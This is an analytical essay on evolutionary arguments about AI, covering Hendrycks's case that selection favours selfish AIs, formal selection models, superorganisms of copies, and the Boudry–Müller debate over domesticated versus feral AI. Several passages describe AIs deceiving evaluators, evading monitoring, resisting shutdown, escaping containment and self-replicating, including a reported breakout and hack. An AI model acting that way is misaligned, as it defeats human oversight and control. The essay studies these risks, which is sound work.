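The paper ends with three suggestions. Hendrycks wants more support for safety research. He would give AIs no rights for the next several decades and avoid building any that can suffer, because rights would limit our ability to control which AIs spread. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the pressure to compete. The other measures may depend on this cooperation. If an artificial conscience costs a company business, its AI will lose ground to rivals without one unless those rivals have to bear the same cost.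 Boudry and Friederich reply that people can select AIs much as breeders select animals, but Hendrycks thinks competition leaves people little choice in what they select.

### Cowen asks for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments. Economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models, and Cowen wanted to see one before accepting such an extreme conclusion. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

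Cowen said any model should include two things. First, people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and most people do not look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can offer AIs contracts. Economists study how a "principal" can motivate an "agent" to work well, usually without being able to observe the agent's effort. If the agent does not mind risk, payment by results can work as well as perfect supervision. An agent that dislikes risk will do less than the ideal amount of work, but often still a fair amount. People might stop investing in an AI that did no work.

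The second proposal works only if the AI wants what the contract offers and cannot fake its results. Models published since 2023 are more directly relevant to the first. Harris's model defines an AI's fitness as the computing power that people allocate to it. Its long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies in each generation. Suppose program A leaves three successors, but each later descendant leaves only one. Program B leaves one successor, and each later descendant leaves two. After ten generations, A's line has three members and B's has 512. People who give most of the computing power to today's best AI may therefore have little effect on which line eventually dominates.

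Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, fitness will approach the highest level the AIs can reach. The effect on people depends on what earns an AI its computing power. If both real ability and skill at deceiving evaluators add to fitness, selection will increase both. Cowen may be right that AIs will evolve to please us, but some might do so by misleading us. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that most of the simulated testing strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well.

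Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deception, though Eurisko's h59 shows that a program can exploit a formal score too.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model Cowen's first point more fully. In their model, an "aligned" AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on copying itself. If aligned AIs only make humanity richer, every AI benefits from the extra resources, including the self-directed ones. Selection then favours the self-directed AIs, so aligned ones need a reward that the others do not get.

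Copies of one AI share the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao suppose that people then restore mainly the copies that have helped them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Each copy behaves in an aligned way with probability f, which its successors inherit. In a normal round, a self-directed copy leaves 2 successors and an aligned copy leaves 1.5. In one round out of ten, a fault shuts down the whole lineage and people restart only the aligned copies. Over those ten rounds, the lineage grows by a factor of

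(2 − 0.5f)⁹ × f

A lineage that is never aligned dies out, and one that is always aligned grows about 38-fold. Growth is highest, at about 79-fold, when f is 0.4. Selection here favours AIs that help people some of the time.

The result depends on people knowing which copies have helped them. If they mistakenly restart half of the self-directed copies as well, the last factor becomes 0.5 + 0.5f, and a lineage that is never aligned does best, growing 256-fold. The same happens if half of the self-directed copies can restart themselves.

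Lo and Zhao also show how the reward for helping could disappear. Working out which AIs deserve restoring takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave the job to others. As AIs become more numerous, people may be able to restore only a small fraction of them. Selection may also favour some alignment, but not enough for humans to survive. In the model, people have some protection as long as AIs cannot restore themselves, because a shrinking human population also weakens the AIs.

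These results support Cowen's view for a period when AIs need us and we can judge them accurately. Hendrycks's pessimism fits a later period when they no longer need us. We cannot use the model to predict how long the first period will last.

### What the copies are copies of

Models like these count AIs or lineages, but people can copy an AI system in whole or in part.

| Possible unit | How it spreads | What its successors inherit |
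|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A company runs more copies, or other people download them. | Everything the model learned in training |
| Fine-tuned variant, a model with extra training for some purpose | Developers copy it or train it further. | Most of the original model's abilities and the changes |
| Prompt, the written instructions a model receives | People copy the text, possibly for use with another model. | The wording, though another model may respond differently |
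| Agent software, the code that gives a model tools and records | Developers reuse the code. | The tools and procedures |
| Firm | It opens new branches, or other firms imitate it. | Usually only some of its methods |

Each of these can undergo selection if it meets Lewontin's conditions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent software evolved while the language model stayed the same. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies the evolution of "constitutions", instructions that set an agent's values. Its AI agents grow hops and barley in a simulated economy and trade them to make beer. The aim is to find populations of constitutions that a few agents with different constitutions cannot invade.

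Selection on one kind of unit, such as firms, can work against selection on another, such as the AI models they use. A firm that readily replaces its AI with a better one may outcompete a firm that keeps an old one. Selection among firms would then favour firms whose models are easy to replace, even if a model that resisted replacement would survive longer within its own firm.

Firms vary and compete, but Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that they do not ordinarily reproduce. A firm could reproduce if it stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, because someone could then copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. Yudkowsky objects that a new company cannot copy its parent's chief executive, but that objection would not apply if the chief executive were an AI.

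### A thousand identical copies

According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. If a thousand such agents were identical in every respect, selection among them would have nothing to work on. A result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem makes this precise. Harris derives it from the Price equation by using fitness itself as the trait. If copying is exact,

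Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

where Var(w) is the variance of fitness, the average squared distance from the mean. In the earlier example of ten AIs with fitnesses of 1 and 3, the variance was 1 and the average was 2, so average fitness would rise by 0.5. Identical copies in identical conditions have the same expected fitness, so the variance is zero and there is no rise.

Identical copies of an AI can soon become different. A developer may fine-tune some of them, or users may give them different instructions. Agents that keep notes will build up different memories if they do different work. Whether selection can act on these differences depends on what people copy. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a copy of the weights includes those changes. A new agent inherits memories only if someone also copies the notes, and instructions only if someone reuses them.

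Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model. It tells half of them never to break the law and the other half not to get caught. The second group brings in more business, so the company replaces each of its members with three new copies and each member of the first group with one. If the new copies keep their predecessors' instructions, the share told not to get caught rises from 50% to 75%. If the company gives every new copy the law-abiding instructions, the share falls to zero, even though selection favoured the other kind. In the Price equation for this second case, selection contributes +0.25 to the change in the share, and the new instructions contribute −0.75.

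A company that controls these defaults can therefore undo much of selection's effect among its own copies, but it can't do this for a rival's model. A thousand identical copies still count as one type in a larger population, and they can replace copies of another model or be replaced by them. Hendrycks adds that an AI might do better to make slightly different versions of itself, because a competitor could find a weakness that all exact copies share.

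### How fast a better copier spreads

Suppose 1% of a population of AIs belongs to a variant that leaves 10% more copies than the rest in each generation. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's share, start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each time. It makes up half of the population when the odds reach 1, after t generations, where

t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

The table shows how long this takes with different advantages and different generation lengths.

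| Copying advantage | Generations from 1% to 50% | If a generation lasts six months | If a generation lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 231 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 48 | 24 years | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 7 | 3½ years | 1 week |

A variant that begins as a single copy may die out by chance before it reaches 1% of the population. Even with a 10% advantage, it has only about an 18% chance of spreading through a large population.

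These figures depend heavily on the length of a generation, which is hard to define for AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, defines a generation as one cycle of improving a model or agent, which could take several months for a new model or a few minutes for a new prompt. Hendrycks imagines AIs changing their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations passing within a human lifetime. A billion generations in eighty years would mean one about every two and a half seconds.

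An AI can change faster than selection can act on its changes. If an AI edits itself a thousand times an hour but customers choose between AIs once a month, it makes about 700,000 edits for each round of selection. Most of those edits will spread or disappear together, regardless of what each one did. For selection to act on them separately, something has to compare their results as quickly as the AI makes them.

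An automatic test could do that, but it would favour only traits that show up during the test. In a one-minute test, an AI gains nothing by making a company dependent on it over several years. The traits that worry Hendrycks most, such as becoming difficult to switch off, may therefore evolve much more slowly than coding skill.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

A group of copies can also begin to act as one unit. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. People could copy such an emulation cheaply, and the copies would diverge and interact. Shulman argues that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations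 or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

Hamilton's rule shows why copies might sacrifice more for each other than human relatives do. Under the rule, selection favours a sacrifice when the benefit to others, multiplied by their relatedness to the one making it, exceeds the loss. Suppose an emulation can delete itself to free up hardware, which lets its group make 1.5 extra copies on average. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so the benefit counts as 1.5 copies against the loss of one, and selection favours the sacrifice. If the beneficiaries were only as closely related as brothers and sisters, with a relatedness of 0.5, the benefit would count as 0.75 and selection would oppose the sacrifice.

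On the forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala summarise Shulman's argument and say that most of a superorganism's advantages come from how easily it can duplicate its members and preserve those with useful traits. Preserved originals could also protect the group from members that stop cooperating. Suppose 1% of the copies start refusing to sacrifice themselves and leave 5% more successors than the others in each round. They would make up half of the group after about 94 rounds. If the group replaced all its members with copies of a trusted original every ten rounds, the refusers would make up only about 1.6% of the group just before the first replacement.

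Selection among such groups would favour members that do not protect themselves, so we cannot simply infer from natural selection that an individual AI would want to survive. But the group as a whole could still be hard to shut down. Shulman thinks superorganisms might be more likely to override human values because their members would coordinate so well, although the same ability could help to solve global problems. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the paper an auxiliary argument for the Singularity Institute's view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

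### When many become one

Biologists use the term "evolutionary transition in individuality" for separate living things becoming parts of a larger one, as when single cells evolved into animals and plants. This requires the whole to reproduce and pass on its own traits, so that its parts succeed or fail together. By this standard, cooperation alone does not make a team of AI agents an individual. The team would come closer to being one if people copied successful teams whole, with every role and working relationship in place. If agents moved freely between teams and people copied them one at a time, selection would still act mainly on the agents.

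Rainey distinguishes "fraternal" transitions, which unite relatives, from "egalitarian" ones, which unite unrelated partners. A superorganism of copies would be the result of a fraternal transition. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could go through a transition together. Rainey has since described three ways this might begin.

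In the first, an AI system influences human life for a long time and accumulates improvements as developers retrain and update it, but it leaves no separate offspring. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, whereas Hendrycks thinks the conditions for natural selection exist among them. They disagree partly about what to count. One company's model, updated year after year, resembles the lone AI whose successors replace it, but several companies' models form a population if their success affects which ones people copy, imitate or abandon.

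In the second, AIs reproduce as independent lineages and form lasting partnerships with people. Conflicts of interest could arise, as they do between species that live together, and each side might need ways to punish a partner that cheats.

In the third, children inherit AIs from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that this would only require transferring algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. A person and an AI would then form a pair that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so selection could act on the pair. But with a human generation of 25 years, the 48 generations in the earlier example would take 1,200 years. The AIs could change many times within one person's life, and selection among AIs might shape them long before selection among pairs had much effect. Firms built around portable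 AI could reproduce much faster than families.

Rainey and Hochberg compare the possible outcome to the origin of complex cells. Two kinds of microbe formed a partnership, and one became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and much of its independence. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, even though we created AI, because selection on the combined individual would not depend on which part came first. He acknowledges that this is speculative. The comparison shows that a founding partner can lose control, but not how likely that is, and it applies only if humans and AI first begin to reproduce as a unit.

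## Selection by human choice and selection without it

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in a similar position to most farm animals and the microbe that became the mitochondrion, which no longer control their own reproduction. They accept that competing AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in number of offspring, but they deny that this is enough to make selfish AIs likely. Dogs also meet these conditions, and many breeds are gentle and obedient.

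### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He describes a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions measure how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich use the idea to ask how much biology can tell us about AI.

| Dimension | Clearest biological cases | AI systems |
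|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with occasional errors | Almost perfect for copied weights, much lower for a retrained model |
| Effect of small changes | Usually a small difference in fitness | Small for some fine-tuning, but one wrong line can break a program |
| Specialised reproduction | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, pass on traits | Weights pass on what a model learned, but most of its conversations leave no trace in them |
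| Reason for success | Mostly the organism's own traits | Partly the system's traits, partly its developer's money and customers |
| Path of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Also between rivals |
| Direction | Nobody plans the changes or the selection | People or AIs often plan both |

A population can be a clear case of natural selection in one respect and a marginal case in another. An empire may outgrow its neighbours without producing a daughter empire. Most computer viruses copy themselves but have no source of variation.

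Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important dimension for AI. Intelligence can direct variation, as when an engineer designs a change, or it can direct selection, as when someone decides which version to keep. They think directing selection matters more, since a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides which animals reproduce. Harris makes the same distinction in his model, where people cannot control which descendants a program designs but can decide whether to run them.

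If a population of AIs is very different from the clearest cases of natural selection, what evolution did to animals is weaker evidence of what it will do to those AIs. This doesn't show that the population is safe.

### The comparison with domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet this standard, but house cats only partly do, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have "gone feral".

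Human control can reverse what selection favours, depending on what the breeder wants. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness. Some breeders of fighting dogs, however, have wanted aggression and produced vicious animals.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, which apply to breeding as well as to evolution in the wild. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of evolution without a breeder. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between the two processes because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both satisfy the same definition, but they think the difference is decisive for predicting which traits will spread.

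They also argue that AI is still domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. Even when developers use an evolutionary algorithm, they decide when to start and stop it and what to do with the results. But a domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs to be lethal, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

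An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular as an explanation of selfishness, because the AI must already be selfish to have something to hide. A Darwinian explanation would also need AIs to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against these traits.

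The reply is only partly convincing. Selection can spread a trait that it did not create. Training could produce a deceptive AI some other way, and the people it deceived might then copy it more often than they copy its honest rivals. Gradual evolution is necessary only if the deception is too complex to arise in one step.

### Whether markets breed selfish AIs

Hendrycks expects competition to override developers' good intentions. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and an accident can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

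Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from reactors and aircraft. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but AI has so many uses that no such list would be complete. Boudry and Friederich think this variety of uses will also bring a variety of tests, which would add selection pressures against selfishness. The other difference is that engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers with early plant breeders, who knew nothing of DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but still chose which plants to grow.

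The aviation example depends on passengers learning about crashes and blaming the airline. Customers may never learn that an AI misled them, or the harm may fall on someone else. Market selection against the behaviour is then much weaker, even though people make every purchase.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that reproduce without supervision. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army builds a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. They would expect many generations of this competition to produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

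But they don't think the end of human control would necessarily bring blind selection. A highly intelligent AI might plan its own evolution, and they ask why it would leave its future to an undirected process. This is a good point about one AI, but if there are many, Metzger's answer to Yudkowsky applies, and competition for resources could still determine which designs last.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a more worried account in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

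The paper's main distinction is between two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AIs. The paper's examples of breeding include programs that generate many versions of a prompt or model and keep the best. Its ecosystem examples include Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

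*Evolvable AI* argues that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. An AI would therefore not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, also argues that machines with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

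Müller and his co-authors also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because, as Ellen also argued, it can design its own improvements. They recommend controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to the institute, human control over reproduction would have to be centralised and complete.

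Boudry replied at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The title refers to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and finds that both halves keep working. Boudry then condensed his reply into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which called the paper's "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the letter that July in *Reply to Boudry*.

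*Evolvable AI* and Boudry disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite copies of themselves. *Evolvable AI* presents it as a step toward an ecosystem, because its search is open-ended and the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that the system is still a case of breeding. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

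Boudry is right that humans set the criteria. The agents propose the changes, but the researchers wrote the rule that turns test scores into chances of reproducing. The system would be much more like an ecosystem if agents could write their own tests or start copies on other people's computers. *Evolvable AI* mentions research on AIs that reward and deploy themselves, which would be steps in that direction.

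### Many users and cheap copies

The paper's first objection is that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. It says the spread of AI models "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on. Users, hobbyists and competing companies all help decide which versions spread.

Boudry answers that domestication never had central control. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners produced new varieties through separate decisions, often without meaning to. He thinks having diverse breeders makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish, since people with different aims select for different traits.

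A trait that helps an AI spread under almost any human aim can become more common everywhere, even though different aims mostly favour different traits. One user may want a coding assistant and another a companion, but both may keep a model that is hard to replace. If a person has to decide on each copy, selection can favour only traits that affect those decisions. That limit disappears once a model can start copies of itself on its own. No central authority could recall every version that people had downloaded.

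### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and his co-authors also argue that breeding AIs will weaken human control in a way that breeding animals did not. Farmers selected cows for milk and crops for size, neither of which helps an organism escape. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. Developers select AIs for cognitive capacity, which in the paper's words means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

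This could happen without anyone wanting it. For example, developers might test ten AIs, make two copies of each of the five best scorers and delete the rest. If three of the five best scorers can evade the developers' monitoring but only one of the other five can, the share with this ability rises from 40% to 60%, although the developers selected only for test scores. The share would stay the same if the ability were equally common in both groups.

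Boudry replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have improved chess programs for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the earlier ones. He thinks such a desire would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are good evidence that an AI can be skilled without being ambitious. They are weaker evidence about control because, like the programs in Yudkowsky's imaginary tournament, they cannot act outside the game. An AI that writes software and uses other computers has many more ways around a restriction, and it might use them just to finish its task. The disagreement is factual and depends on how strongly the abilities that developers select for correlate with the ability to evade those developers.

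### What later users select

An AI may pass through several rounds of selection. The paper argues that even if its developer favours docility, platforms may later favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and criminals may favour skill at attacking computers. Companies that want to be first to market may neglect safety. These later choices could bring back traits that the developer tried to remove.

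The effects of the stages multiply. If a trait makes a developer half as likely to release a variant, but users make three times as many copies of each variant with the trait that does get out, the overall effect on fitness is

0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The trait spreads despite the developer's efforts. To stop it, the developer would have to make variants with the trait less than a third as likely to reach users.

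Boudry accepts that later users may select for harmful traits, but says they are still breeders. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the resulting harm came from the pursuit of profit. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition between AI companies has produced a race toward better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests.

Neither side disputes that someone could breed a harmful AI, but they disagree over whether to call its traits "selfish" when people wanted them. Rinehart's claim concerns facts, but it applies mainly to the companies that first release a model, while the objection is about the people who get the model later.

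### Judging AIs by their behaviour

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues write that people will inevitably judge complex AIs by their "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's observable traits. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between making an AI useful and keeping it controllable.

Rare failures are hard to find in testing. If an AI fails on average once in 100,000 uses, and each use is independent, testers need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If people then use the AI ten million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day.

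Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genes. He grants that doing the same with AI carries risks.

This reply shows that breeders can work without understanding how the things they breed work internally, but not that they would notice an AI behaving well only because it had recognised a test. Dogs do not study the criteria they are judged by, whereas *The Selfish Machine?* itself accepts that an AI with enough understanding of its situation, if it were already selfish, would try to subvert its own domestication.

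Breeding can also fail with an entirely honest AI, if the test measures the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows this with a model in which each member of a lineage takes one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability p and the second succeeds the rest of the time. Only members that took the successful action leave successors. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest if a fraction p of its members take the first action. If the fraction is f instead, the growth it loses in each generation, measured as a natural logarithm, is

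p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Let p be 0.8 and f be 0.7. The loss is about 0.026, so the lineage typically grows about 2.5% less in each generation than it could. If an evaluator wrongly treats 0.6 as the ideal, an AI that improves by the evaluator's standard will move f from 0.7 to 0.6. Its measured performance will rise while its real loss grows to about 0.092, or nearly 9% less growth per generation.

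Comparing more variants in each generation only brings the AI to the wrong target sooner. In this model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real results instead of the evaluator's scores. Natural selection helps only because growth is the true objective here. If people want something else, it may move the AI away from what they want.

### Containment that selects for escape

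Both sides agree that if people tried to wipe out AIs that were already reproducing and evolving freely, the variants that survived would leave more successors, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *Evolvable AI* warns that attempts at control will select for the ability to get round them "unless 100% efficient".

Suppose there are a million ordinary feral programs and one resistant variant, and each would leave four copies a day if nobody interfered. A daily clean-up removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, so each day the ordinary type shrinks to 0.4 times its size while the resistant type doubles. After nine days, fewer than 800 programs remain, but about two-thirds of them are resistant. By day twenty there are again about a million programs, almost all resistant. This assumes that the resistant type does not die out by chance while it is still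 rare.

Even so, containment doesn't have to be perfect. If each program would otherwise leave R copies and the clean-up removes a fraction d of them, a variant declines when

R(1 − d) < 1

If R is 4, removing more than 75% of every variant would eventually eliminate them all. The clean-up would still favour the more resistant variants, but the numbers of every variant would be falling. The danger is that a new variant might appear that the clean-up removes less often.

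Boudry thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. He considers computer viruses the closest existing comparison, and they have competed with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. Some even change their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up before every computer is infected. Docile AIs could help hunt feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely kill off all their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey.

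The record of computer viruses is less reassuring than he suggests. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most viruses have no source of variation, so human programmers make nearly all the improvements. Defenders have had decades of practice against hackers, but very little against software that evolves by itself.

The comparison with parasites depends on whether feral AIs would need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but an AI that could maintain its own hardware would be more like a competitor. The institute's summary warns that such systems would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry mentions that competitors have caused extinctions before, when our ancestors wiped out several species of large animal. He thinks feral AIs would be in a weaker position than those hunters because they would face domesticated AIs as well as people. That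 is plausible if the domesticated AIs are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain under control.

### What "selfish" means

Part of the dispute comes from using the word "selfish" in several senses. In the sense that Richard Dawkins made famous, a gene is selfish if we can describe its effects as helping it to spread. A cocker spaniel's genes are selfish in this sense because people who like floppy ears breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich think this description adds little when a breeder's preferences already explain the ears. An AI would be selfish in the ordinary sense if it aimed to survive, and perhaps to reproduce, regardless of what its designers wanted.

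*Evolvable AI* asks who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating chemical. Boudry answers that the plants manipulated people only in the sense that spaniels manipulate people. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because both sides agree on why the plants spread.

Whether breeding counts as natural selection is also a question about words. Godfrey-Smith treats artificial selection as a type of natural selection, as do the philosophers Caponi and Robert Brandon, both cited in *The causes of COVID-19*. Boudry and Friederich's argument does not depend on denying this.

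But an AI that is "selfish" only in the first sense can still cause harm. The parasites that evolve in digital worlds have no wish to survive, yet they reproduce at the expense of other programs. So even if an AI lacks a human kind of selfishness, its evolution could be harmful.

The disagreement about deception is also partly about words and partly about facts. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AIs leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. A moth's markings can deceive because the genes behind them spread when predators are fooled. A language model, he says, imitates deceptive people in its training text, and its future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone is fooled.

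He supports this with an essay on AI and evolution by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". He also points out that many AI products are now compound systems, which may call on dozens of models for brief tasks and have no lasting, unified entity whose survival could be at stake.

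Drexler's account explains why ordinary development need not produce an animal's drive to stay alive. It fits the training of a model better than what happens after release, when customers choose between whole products. A compound system can also spread as a unit if people copy the software that coordinates its models.

Boudry's claim about deception is also too strong, because a model that misleads its users may earn high ratings, and its developer may then run more copies of it. Boudry argues that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, which lowers the fitness of deception. But retraining works only against the deception that companies catch, and how much they miss is an empirical question.

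### How close the ecosystem is

The two sides also disagree about how soon AIs might go feral. *Evolvable AI* asks whether we are approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison. They meant that people knew in advance how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

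The reply argues that the risk is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or spread to other computers by exploiting security flaws. Its authors accept that this ability did not evolve but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. *What Does AI Want?* does not discuss these experiments, although they are directly relevant to who controls reproduction.

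Copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a language model that reproduced with heritable variation. It did so inside a controlled environment that supplied the computing, training and sampling it needed, much as a virus relies on a host cell to reproduce. The paper adds that such a system could end its own evolution by learning to copy itself perfectly.

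In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* took this as proof that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The incident shows that people can lose control of what AIs do. To show that people had also lost control of how AIs reproduce, we would need evidence that the agents left lasting copies that passed on their differences.

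It is also unclear how much evolution would be needed after an escape. Boudry writes of thousands of generations in one essay and millions of rounds of selection in the other, but doesn't calculate either figure. If a generation lasted one minute, a thousand would take about 17 hours and a million about two years. If it lasted a month, a thousand would take about 83 years.

Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should not wait for such numbers. They cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry thinks the principle fails to account for the harm of giving up a technology, and blames it for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. But he accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment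 and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

To enforce such a ban, regulators need a way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it. Based on Lewontin's conditions, the assessment could measure, among other things, how many copies start without a person's decision, how closely they resemble the original, and how much their differences affect further copying.

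## What experiments with evolving programs and AI agents show

In a simulation, researchers can record every copy a program makes, how each copy differs from the original, and how many copies it makes in turn. The biologist Thomas Ray described an early experiment of this kind, a digital world called Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991).

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray gave Tierra its own machine language, with only 32 instructions. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program, which leaves few working variants for selection to act on. He also wanted programs that could not run outside Tierra, because a virus that evolved on real computers might be hard to get rid of.

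In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a run began with a single program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The memory had room for about 60,000 instructions. The program's descendants typically filled the memory to an 80% limit after the computer had executed about 400,000 instructions. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room, usually starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

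Tierra flipped one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied as programs reproduced themselves. A copy of the original program therefore had roughly a 3–8% chance of containing such an error, and most copies were exact.

In Tierra, flipping one bit in a self-copying program was enough to produce a parasite. Each program marked important places in its code with short patterns, and a single change could make the pattern at the start of the copying routine match the one at the end of the program. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run one another's code, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine.

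In Tierra, parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. The original program took about 800 instructions to copy itself, and the memory held about 375 such programs, so one generation took roughly 300,000 instructions. By that estimate, parasites appeared after roughly ten generations. Boudry expects that a desire to dominate would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. Tierra's parasites had no desires, but they show that a simple way of exploiting others can evolve much sooner.

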